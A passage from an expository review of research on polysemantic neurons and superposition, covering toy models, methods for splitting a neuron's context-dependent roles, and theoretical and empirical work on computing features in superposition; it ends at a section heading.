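A neuron may respond to unrelated things because the network doesn't represent them as directions. Suppose properties A and B can each be present or absent. Let neuron 1 be active when exactly one of them is present, and neuron 2 when B is present. A alone gives the activations (1, 0), B alone gives (1, 1), both together give (0, 1), and neither gives (0, 0). These are all distinct, so the activations determine which properties are present. Neuron 1 responds to A alone and to B alone, but if each property had a direction, the two together would give (2, 1). This isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as properties and the activations for A and B don't add.

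It is harder to say whether trained networks use codes like this. Chan cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in which multiplying the activations of one InceptionV1 layer by a constant changed the network's answer from "cougar" to "fire screen". If features are directions, this multiplies all their values equally and keeps their proportions the same. The answer could still change even if the code were perfectly linear, because later layers add biases that don't grow with the activations. More direct evidence comes from a January 2024 report by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers found that forcing a one-layer transformer's activations to be sparse could lead it to use nonlinear representations. Chan still expects that linear features explain the vast majority of what networks do, because linear probes and steering work so well.

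A more extreme possibility is a code in which single neurons mean nothing. Twenty neurons that are each on or off have about a million combinations, so a network could use each combination as an arbitrary label for one memorised item. Each neuron would then be active for around half a million unrelated items. Calling every item a feature with its own direction would describe twenty binary digits as a million features. Theorists have designed ReLU networks that memorise data in roughly this way, by extracting binary digits from their inputs or weights. Chan thinks training is unlikely to produce these designs, since many of them need exponentially large or small weights. He doesn't rule out dense binary codes in networks that memorise large amounts of uniformly distributed data.

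### Overlap with neurons to spare

Even when features do overlap, the layer may have plenty of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. They trained a relative of the toy models from the previous section, with d features and at least as many neurons. It had no biases, it saw only one feature at a time, and a penalty kept its hidden activations sparse. The loss for feature i, with direction vᵢ, was

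(1 − |vᵢ|²)² + (sum of ReLU(vᵢ · vⱼ)² over all j ≠ i) + λ(sum of the absolute values of vᵢ's entries)

The first term is smallest when the direction has length one, the second penalises positive overlap, and the third is the sparsity penalty with strength λ.

Each direction starts with small random entries on all the neurons. The first term makes each entry grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every entry at the same rate. Large entries therefore grow and small ones disappear. As the direction approaches length one, growth slows and more entries disappear until only one is left. Each feature thus ends up on a single neuron, usually the one where it started out strongest.

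In a network with m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron. Half the time, their entries have the same sign, so the features interfere and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. Otherwise, the signs are opposite, and the ReLU at the output removes the negative value. Sharing the neuron then doesn't increase the loss, so training never separates the features. With d features, there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, each with a 1/(2m) chance of sharing a neuron this way, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about d²/(4m).

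Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results followed this formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the narrowest model and still gives 4 for the widest, which has sixteen neurons for every feature.

These pairs have opposite directions, and a ReLU decoder recovers both features, so they are in superposition in the broad sense, though not because of a shortage of neurons. The cause affects how wide a layer must be to remove polysemanticity. If the cause is a shortage, as many neurons as features would be enough, but accidental sharing disappears only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which is 100 million for 10,000 features.

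The mechanism may not carry over to ordinary MLP layers. The hidden neurons in this model have no nonlinearity, so they can use positive values for one feature and negative values for another. A ReLU neuron can't do this, so the network would need another way to tell the features apart, such as the context in which each occurs. One commenter on the report also predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together in training. The report's team replied that assuming they don't is fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test it. A later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in neuron activations can have the same effect as the sparsity penalty.

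Other toy models also contain unnecessary polysemantic neurons. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made networks more monosemantic without increasing the loss, just by changing which local minimum training reached.

### What a shortage of neurons predicts

The case for superposition rests on more than mixed neurons. In toy models, a shortage of dimensions causes features to share them. The theory also predicts that features will share more as they become sparser and less as the layer gets wider.

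The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), makes the first prediction precise. Shi and colleagues explain that the result depends on a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare, extreme values. The best solution gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing when kurtosis is below 3, the value for a normal distribution, but has features of intermediate importance share dimensions when it is above 3. For a feature that is on with probability p and otherwise off, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 1 when p is 50 per cent and about 18 when p is 5 per cent. It rises above 3 when p falls below about 21 per cent, so most of the specific features one might look for in text, such as a mention of a dog, would be well above the threshold.

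Sparsity doesn't separate the explanations very well, because imperfect training should also leave more sparse features mixed. Width is more informative. If a shortage of neurons is the cause, features no longer need to share once there are as many neurons as features, whereas accidental sharing declines only in inverse proportion to width. But researchers can't use this difference without knowing how many features a network represents, and they can't infer that from the number of properties in the world. As Chan points out, a model with 10,000 dimensions might represent only ten of ten million available features.

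Chan also cites Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia language models and could recover concepts cleanly from small groups of them. Overlapping feature directions would produce this result, but so would orthogonal directions that each span a few neurons.

### How much does each cause contribute?

Nobody has measured what share of the polysemantic neurons in a trained language model comes from a shortage of neurons, from accidents of training or from the other causes. Lecomte and colleagues left open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is necessary or incidental, and in a September 2026 survey Shi and colleagues still held that a neuron's mixed responses don't settle what causes them. Chan guessed that superposition causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity. He also had no concrete example of polysemanticity without superposition in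 a real model, and wasn't sure what one would look like.

A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers may look polysemantic because it represents the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied this small part of the question by comparing MLP activations for 407 words with several meanings in nine models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with two different meanings than for two different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

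They then applied standard polysemanticity scores to these sentences. Of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent shared a word. They caution that this figure may not hold for text in general, because they chose words with several meanings. When they corrected the scores for GPT-2, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They regard this as a conservative lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that detect each word most clearly.

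## How can one neuron play different roles in different contexts?

Whatever causes a neuron to respond to unrelated things, the way it does so is simple: many different subsets of its inputs can push its weighted sum above zero. Because its outgoing weights don't change, later layers can tell the subsets apart only from the size of the activation or from what other neurons are doing. (A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so its sign can help too.)

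### Two neurons and three pairs

Suppose a layer has six inputs, a to f, each either 0 or 1, and that in the data they usually come on in the pairs ab, cd and ef. The layer has two neurons with activations n₁ and n₂:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b + e + f − 1)

| Inputs that are on | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 |
| c, d | 1 | 0 |
| e, f | 0 | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 |
| c, d, e, f | 1 | 1 |

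Neuron 1 plays one role when ab activates it and another when cd does. Its activation is 1 in both cases, so that value alone can't distinguish them, but neuron 2 is active for ab and ef and not for cd. The next layer can therefore detect cd with ReLU(n₁ − n₂), ef with ReLU(n₂ − n₁) and ab with ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1). Each of these gives 1 for its own pair and 0 for the other two.

The last two rows of the table show where this code fails. The stray pair ac produces the same activations as cd, and so do ad, bc and bd. When cd and ef are on together, they produce the same activations as ab. The code works only because the data rarely contains these combinations. A third neuron that reads c, d, e and f with the same weights and bias would remove both confusions. It would give 1 for cd but 0 for ac, and 0 for ab but 3 for cd with ef.

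The same two neurons also fit the account based on overlapping directions. The three pairs have the directions (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first overlaps with both of the others. Suppose only whole pairs occur, each independently with probability p. Every combination then produces different activations, except that ab alone produces the same ones as cd and ef together. A decoder that always interprets these activations as ab alone is wrong with probability p²(1 − p). This gives each feature an R² of 1 − p, or 0.95 if each pair is on 5 per cent of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, the layer meets both conditions in the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use.

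The activations are only approximately additive here. When ab and cd are on together, the activations are (3, 1), but adding their directions gives (2, 1) because the sum subtracts neuron 1's bias twice instead of once. Still, context-dependent roles and superposition can both describe this layer. The roles describe which inputs drive each neuron, and the directions describe what the next layer has to read.

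### Sorting examples by what drove the neuron

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which subsets of a neuron's inputs matter. Dreyer and colleagues' method, PURE, estimates them from examples and divides the neuron by its upstream circuits. They studied neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet, a family of image classifiers, and collected the 100 test images that activated each neuron most. For each image, they multiplied the activation of every neuron in the layer below by the gradient, the rate at which the upper neuron's activation changes with the lower one's. If the upper neuron is an active ReLU neuron that reads the lower layer directly, this product is the weight times the input, which is one term of the upper neuron's weighted sum.

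So each image has a list of contributions. Dreyer and colleagues grouped these lists with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, usually two in this case. They then assigned each new image to the group whose average list was closest to its own. One split separated lipsticks from boars. Another separated white spots on dark round objects from white spots on bird wings, though these two groups could just as well represent one feature.

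They then cropped each image to the part that excited the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that places similar images close together. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on the activations of the neuron's whole layer, and almost as distinct as groups made by running a separate vision model on the crops. The whole layer's activations reflect everything in the picture, including things that have little to do with the neuron. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also vary with whether the picture contains an airplane or a boat.

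In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) applied a similar idea to GPT-2 small. The method multiplies each entry of a neuron's input vector by the matching incoming weight and keeps the products as a list instead of adding them up. Foote ran 10,000 web texts through the model and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75 per cent of its maximum activation. A clustering algorithm then merged similar lists until the remaining groups were too different to merge, so the number of groups could vary between neurons. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups, two of them about numbers of events. In another neuron, examples of the main role outnumbered those of a rarer one by almost 50 to 1, so somebody reading only a handful would probably have missed the rarer role.

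The distances were 0.21 within groups and 0.73 between them, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Without the weights, they were 0.31 and 0.63, so multiplying by the weights seems to help pick out what the neuron responded to. The gap between the two distances is less informative, because the algorithm stopped merging groups at a distance of 0.5.

A harder problem is that the apparent number of roles can depend on the choice of axes. GPT-2's neurons read from the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't single out any coordinates. For a neuron with weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give elementwise products of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles and look like two roles. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0), the inputs become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and both products are (1, 0). Now there seems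 to be one role, although the neuron still computes the same thing. Foote argues that using the model's own vectors and weights reduces the risk of imposing outside structure, but the choice of axes can still impose some. PURE is less exposed to this problem because it divides the sum over neurons in the layer below, whose nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis.

### Does the size of the activation reveal the role?

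If neuron 1 in the example had weights of 2 on a and b, it would output 3 for ab and 1 for cd, so the next layer could distinguish them using this neuron alone. But if the inputs could take intermediate values, ab at half strength would also produce an output of 1. The size of the output identifies the neuron's role only if different roles produce outputs in separate ranges.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that one neuron often plays different roles in different contexts. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that a transformer layer passes on, not hidden units of an MLP. For each coordinate and topic, their method, NeuronLens, takes the coordinate's values over texts on that topic and assigns the topic the range within 2.5 standard deviations of their mean. To erase a topic, they set a coordinate to zero only when its value fell in that range,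 and compared this with always setting it to zero. They tested both approaches on the 50 per cent of coordinates most active for the topic in GPT-2, and on the most active 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B.

| Model and task | Intervention | Fall in accuracy on the target topic (points) | Fall on the other topics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | Always zero | 87.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2, news topics | Zero within range | 84.9 | 6.3 |
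| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | Always zero | 81.0 | 15.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | Zero within range | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | Always zero | 93.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama, news topics | Zero within range | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | Always zero | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | Zero within range | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Working with ranges also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) rose from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 when the coordinates were always set to zero.

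The GPT-2 results are fairly impressive, though on the news task, the model's confidence in the correct answer for the other topics fell more when the intervention used ranges than when it didn't. In Llama, the other topics still lost about half to two thirds of their accuracy when one was erased, which would be unlikely if the topics occupied separate ranges. The comparison also favours ranges, because an intervention that leaves some values unchanged should do less damage wherever the boundaries lie. A better baseline would use random ranges that leave the same number of values unchanged.

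### Neurons that separate similar inputs

The methods so far start from topics or recognisable examples. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) instead looked for what they call entangled neurons, which respond very differently to similar inputs. They mainly measured the distribution of a neuron's weighted sum across many tokens. For most neurons in the Pythia and Llama models, this distribution is close to a bell curve, but a small group have irregular distributions with long tails or several peaks.

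They rescaled each neuron's sums to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then calculated the Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution:

distance = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a fraction z of the neuron's sums fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the corresponding value for the normal distribution. The result is the average distance the sums would have to move to form a normal distribution. Neurons with a large average distance, called Wasserstein neurons, also tended to give very different sums for similar inputs.

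Wasserstein neurons are unusually sensitive to losing connections. When the group pruned the weights of 3 per cent of neurons in every MLP of Llama-3-8B, performance fell much more if these were Wasserstein neurons than if they were random neurons or those with the largest weights. When the group removed at least 95 per cent of the chosen neurons' weights, performance collapsed if they were Wasserstein neurons but not if they were random ones.

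They then sorted each layer's inputs into 16 clusters and pruned a separate copy of the weights for each cluster. If a neuron uses different input subsets in different contexts, each copy should need only some of the connections. In Llama-2-7B at 90 per cent sparsity, this improved the approximation of a typical neuron (distance 0.050) by 18 per cent and that of a Wasserstein neuron (distance 0.524) by 77 per cent. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, the average distance within clusters was lower than the original distance for 98 per cent of the Wasserstein neurons, with a median fall of 42 per cent.

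This fits the idea of context-dependent roles, but an irregular distribution doesn't require them. A neuron could have only one role, detecting a single property, with its sum taking one value when the property is present and another when it is absent. If the two cases were equally common, its distance would be about 0.54, slightly higher than that of the Wasserstein neuron from Llama. Sawmya and colleagues also counted how many bell curves they needed to fit each neuron's distribution, and this number had almost no relation to how much the neuron benefited from clustering. If each role produced its own peak, we would expect some relation. A follow-up, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), extends the study of these neurons to other models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

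### What happens if neurons really are split?

In the two-neuron example, we could replace neuron 1 with two neurons, one that reads a and b and one that reads c and d, each with a bias of −1. The number of incoming weights stays at four. The pair ac no longer activates either neuron, because each receives only a single 1, which the bias cancels.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, split neurons in trained networks. Their simplest task has 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four, and the correct answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one group are on. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons, then replaced each neuron with two, dividing its incoming weights between them and copying its bias and outgoing weights. To offset the extra outgoing weights and keep the number of non-zero weights the same, they removed the smallest weights.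 They then continued training.

The original network, trained further in the same way, reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. The split network reached 99.4 per cent when each group's four inputs stayed together, and 88.7 per cent when the division was random.

A random division helps because it breaks up collisions faster than it breaks up the groups. Two groups of four inputs collide fully in a neuron only if all eight inputs reach it. After a random division in two, eight given inputs stay together about one time in 128, while the four inputs of a single group stay together about one time in eight. For groups of k inputs and a division into α parts, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2k−1). With enough neurons, the inputs of each group are still likely to all reach the same neuron somewhere.

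Splitting also improved accuracy on four image-classification tasks, especially in narrow layers, and in some cases doubled it. On these tasks, dividing inputs according to structure in the trained weights worked no better than dividing them at random. The gains therefore suggest that sharing neurons reduces accuracy, but they don't show which roles shared a neuron. More neurons also give a network more thresholds, which could help even without interference. Kong and colleagues partly addressed this by testing networks with the same number of neurons and weights as the split ones, but whose new neurons could share inputs. These networks generally did worse, so the extra neurons don't explain the whole gain.

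Their experiments used small networks, none of which were transformers. Other researchers try to divide whole weight matrices into parts that the network uses on different inputs, rather than dividing only the inputs of individual neurons.

### Roles set by the other active neurons

A neuron's contribution also depends on which other neurons are active. In a ReLU layer, inactive neurons add nothing to the output, and each active neuron adds its outgoing weights scaled by its weighted sum. So as long as the same neurons stay active, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Inputs with the same pattern of active neurons form a flat-sided region called a polytope, and crossing one of its sides normally switches one neuron on or off. The same holds across several ReLU layers, where the pattern includes the neurons in every layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the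 Polytope Lens*, by Black, Sharkey and colleagues, proposes groups of neighbouring polytopes as the units of representation, because the network usually applies similar linear maps to inputs in neighbouring polytopes.

In the two-neuron example, cd activates only neuron 1, while ab activates both neurons. The pattern of active neurons therefore distinguishes the two roles of neuron 1. It can't distinguish ab alone from cd and ef together, because the activations are identical. It also can't distinguish ab alone from ab and cd together, although the sizes of the activations would.

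Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. The first was that regions of activation space (polytopes) should have a single meaning even where directions don't. When they clustered GPT-2's tokens using only which neurons were active, not how strongly, examples with similar meanings still ended up together. ("Active" is an approximation here because GPT-2's nonlinearity is smooth.) But many of the directions they found with a standard decomposition method also kept their meaning across polytopes, so this evidence doesn't favour polytopes over directions.

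They also expected more boundaries between the activations for dissimilar inputs. In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between activations for images of different classes than between those for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

The third prediction concerned the earlier experiment in which scaling up the activations for a cougar changed the network's answer. If polytope boundaries mark where a direction's meaning changes, the answer should change where boundaries are dense. Instead, boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero, while many answers changed far from zero, where boundaries were sparse.

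For a ReLU network, the polytope description is exact, but the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues concede that they don't yet have a way to turn the polytopes into features that a person could understand one at a time.

### Would any neuron split in two?

Clustering can divide data into groups even when no distinct groups exist. If we cut a bell curve with standard deviation 1 down the middle, the halves have averages of −0.8 and 0.8 and standard deviations of only 0.6. They look like two separate groups, although the data has a single peak. PURE is partly protected against this because it sorts images by one measure and scores them by another. But a gradual change within a single feature, such as the angle of a dog's head, could still show up in both measures.

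One response is to compare each neuron's clusters with what chance would produce. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, did this for ResNet-50. For each channel, which is one neuron's weights applied at every position in an image, they clustered the 50 image patches that excited it most, using CLIP to measure similarity. They then scored three things:

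- S, how well separated the clusters are.
- Q, how closely the clusters match the images' class labels.
- D, how clearly each cluster matches one text description better than the next best.

They compared each of the three scores with 20 randomised versions and converted it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of these three numbers. A real channel outscored a randomised one about 98.7 per cent of the time in the last stage of the network, and about 94 per cent of the time in the stage before it.

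The randomised versions behind those figures don't test the objection. For S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patches' CLIP vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The separation between clusters should therefore stay the same, apart from small differences caused by the clustering algorithm's random starting points. Yet they report that S alone perfectly distinguished real channels from randomised ones in the last stage. Either their code did something different from what they describe, or the score reflects an artefact of the procedure.

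For Q, they shuffle which patch belongs to which cluster. This is a fair test of whether the clusters match the class labels, but clusters in a random set of patches would probably match them too, because CLIP tends to place images of the same class together whichever neuron selected them. The rankings were also unstable, with a correlation of only about 0.4 between those based on 40 patches and those based on 50.

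Gupta and Kumar's intervention is more informative. In ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the patch that excited the channel most. The activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the channel's other cluster. This shows that the clusters matter to the channel, but the fall is strange if the neuron has two roles, since the patches in both clusters strongly excited it. Perhaps a patch has its usual effect only in suitable surroundings.

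A stricter test would run the same clustering on random directions in the layer. Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as individual coordinates, so comparing the neuron's examples only with a random set of examples is too weak a test. We could attribute the roles to the neuron itself only if its examples formed more distinct clusters than those of a random direction.

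## Can shared neurons compute new features or only carry them?

The toy models of superposition described so far only store feature values for a decoder to read back. Networks also have to compute features that aren't given directly in their inputs, such as whether a picture contains both a dog and a ball. The two-neuron layer in the previous section does this on a small scale, detecting three pairs of inputs as long as stray combinations are rare. But knowing how many features a layer can store isn't enough to work out how many new ones it can compute.

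Computing new features requires the nonlinearity. If a linear readout of two inputs, a and b, returns 0 when both are off and when only one is on, then neither input affects it, so it must also return 0 when both are on. A ReLU neuron can compute the AND of the two inputs, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. But d inputs form d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer with one neuron for each pair would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs.

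The layer that supplies the inputs can be much narrower. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions it needs if the inputs have random overlapping directions and a random set of them is on. For a million inputs with 20 on, their formulas give roughly 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions, depending on each neuron's threshold and the standard of success. Keeping the expected number of errors near zero takes more dimensions than usually getting every output right, because a rare combination of inputs can cause many errors at once. But each pair still has its own neuron, about 500 billion in all, so the neurons share only their inputs.

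### Detecting every pair with shared neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a model whose computed features share neurons. Their task, universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs so that a linear readout can recover each one within a fixed error when at most k inputs are on. The readout has its own weights, so the model is effectively two layers deep, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes when setting up its own version of the task.

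In the construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its activation is therefore one less than the number of its inputs that are on, or 0 if none are. The readout tests whether a and b are both on by averaging the activations of all the neurons that receive both.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 40,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each input with probability 0.05. A typical pair then has about 100 neurons in common. If a and b are the only inputs on, all 100 have an activation of 1, and so does their average. If only a is on, they all stay at 0. Errors arise when other active inputs reach the same neurons, and they always make the reading too high. The average readings in this example are:

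| State of the pair | 3 inputs on in total | 20 inputs on in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| One on | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Neither on | 0.01 | 0.36 |

When three inputs are on, any threshold near one half works for a typical pair. When 20 are on, the readout for a pair with only one of its inputs on is 0.95, almost the same as for a pair with both inputs on and no others.

Sparse connections keep the error down because each additional active input reaches only about 5 per cent of the pair's neurons. Halving the connection probability would halve the main error, but it would also quarter the number of neurons each pair shares, so the layer would have to be four times as wide to keep the same number.

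Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed k, a width proportional to (log d)⁸/ε² is enough to keep every error below ε. This is far less than the number of pairs when d is very large, but it doesn't help at ordinary sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion. With all constants set to 1 and ε set to 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair. The true requirement may be much lower, since the proof has to cover every pair and every permitted input. The example above has small average errors with only 40,000 neurons, though some pairs would have much larger errors.

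The inputs can also be in superposition. The layer then reads each one approximately along its own direction, and a single weight matrix can combine this step with the random connections. The theorem gives a width of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives d^(2/3).

Errors become a bigger problem when one such layer feeds another. A feature is linearly separable if some threshold on a linear readout always distinguishes on from off. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be linearly separable even though no MLP layer can make their AND linearly separable, because the gap between on and off may be too small. Their deep networks therefore alternate layers that compute with layers that reduce errors in the stored values. They note that the output of GPT-2 small barely changes when its activations change slightly, which is a possible sign of similar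 error correction, but they call this weak evidence.

### A limit from counting

Storing d′ features takes only about log d′ dimensions if few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing them generally takes far more.

Suppose a network with a fixed architecture must be able to carry out any task in a family, with only its parameters changing between tasks. In one family, each task is to compute the ANDs of an ordered list of d′ pairs. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists, roughly d′ log d′. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, each with an m × m weight matrix, then m² must be at least about d′ log d′, so the width m must be at least about √(d′ log d′).

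Another family consists of all the ways to rearrange the inputs. Specifying one order of a million inputs takes about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 1.2 million parameters, or a single square matrix about 1,075 neurons wide. By comparison, the formula for storage, with its constant set to 1, gives about 20 dimensions for a million inputs.

Rearranging inputs doesn't create any new features, so the bound here comes from the need to be able to carry out any task in the family. A network that only had to leave its inputs in place could be much simpler. Universal AND can use fewer neurons than the bound because detecting every pair is a single task, and the information about which output belongs to which pair is in the readout weights, which don't count towards the layer's width.

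The bound on bits applies to any architecture and activation function, even with only two inputs on at a time. It also holds if the network errs on a fixed fraction of inputs below one half, provided the tasks differ on enough inputs. If errors are allowed and the outputs can come in any order, Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker bound, on the order of d′ bits, for lists of up to half of all pairs. The width must still grow at least as fast as √d′, under the same assumptions about layers and parameters. The number of features such a network can compute therefore grows at most roughly as the square of its width, while the number it can store can grow exponentially.

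Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the limit. When at most two inputs are on, these networks compute any list of d′ ANDs exactly, with about √d′ log d′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Their extension to v active inputs multiplies the size of the network by about v2^v log d. For 20 active inputs, v2^v alone is about 21 million.

In universal AND, each input has its own random set of neurons, and the readout for a pair uses the neurons the two sets share. For inputs that contribute to few outputs, Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and connect both of the output's inputs to every neuron in that set. They use input-based sets for the rest. A neuron in several output channels receives a separate pair of inputs for each channel, much like the input subsets behind context-dependent roles.

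### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) included a later example, which turned out to be more doubtful, as a test case for a method of splitting a network's weights into parts. The network had only 50 ReLU neurons but had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs xᵢ, each usually 0 and otherwise between −1 and 1. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the xᵢ part.

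The obvious solution is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, though they couldn't settle whether it did.

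Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network first embedded its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so the residual connection returned each input with a little of all the others mixed in. To correct for this, the neurons had to fit

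y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they trained with mixing and then continued on clean targets, the advantage disappeared at once. Random matrices worked about as well as the original M, and the loss fell as their entries grew, up to a typical size of about 0.03.

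Oddly, the harder target led to a lower loss, and Shi and colleagues don't fully explain why. The neurons mostly read and wrote within a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the obvious solution at some noise levels, but by less than the trained weights did. Shi and colleagues also point out that the curves come from single runs with no error bars. Still, if the network had been computing 100 functions, removing the mixing should have left some of its advantage.

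Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then changed the loss. (Heimersheim worked on all three papers.) They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(xᵢ), and made each input active 2 per cent of the time. The network still learned only 50 of the 100 functions when trained on squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Its fourth-power loss was then about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution.

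Raising errors to a higher power penalizes large errors more heavily. One error of 1 and one of 0 have a total squared error of 1, almost the same as the 0.98 from two errors of 0.7. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so spreading the error gives a much lower total. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similarly even spread.

In the fourth-power network, each input has a weight of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons and about −0.02 on the others. Each neuron has the larger weight for 10 to 12 inputs. If one input is 0.5 and another is −0.5, their contributions to a shared neuron cancel and the neuron stays off, but the positive input can still activate most of its other neurons. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, which lets them combine the activations of these neurons into an estimate.

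Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activations that one input produced onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the largest output became the second input's, so which neurons are active determines the output. They also rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three numbers: a weight for connected neurons, a weight for all the others and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. A pattern designed to give every input five neurons with little overlap did equally well, so the pattern that training found hardly matters.

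This is good evidence that 50 neurons can learn to approximate 100 nonlinear functions, with some loss of accuracy. The network's outputs for active inputs are only about 81 per cent of the correct value, because smaller outputs also reduce leakage into the outputs that should be zero. The task is also a simple form of computation, since each output depends on just one input. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, a different loss from either of these, so it isn't clear which result is the better guide to them.

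### Matching weights in trained networks

Tasks that combine inputs provide another test. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, to evaluate logical formulas such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄". They wanted to know whether training would ever produce output channels like those in the earlier construction.

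In a hand-built example, x₃ and x₆ both have weight 1 on neurons 4 and 10 and weight 0 on all other neurons. Neurons 4 and 10 have a bias of −1, so each computes the AND of the two inputs. Other ANDs can use overlapping sets of neurons. A researcher can find which neurons compute an AND without running the network, by looking for inputs with matching patterns of weights. Adler and colleagues did this using only the signs of the trained weights. Matching patterns appeared much more often than expected by chance, and for some of the tasks they could work out the whole computation from the weights.

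They also made the formulas longer, and accuracy eventually broke down. They attribute this to the network running out of ways to fit the channels together without too much overlap, and it didn't seem to have another strategy.

The output channels bear more directly on the question of roles than the 100-function network does, because each of a neuron's input subsets corresponds to a particular AND. But the researchers knew which ANDs the formulas contained. In a language model, they would have to guess which combinations the network computes, and the natural way to check a guess is with a probe.

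### Why a successful probe proves little

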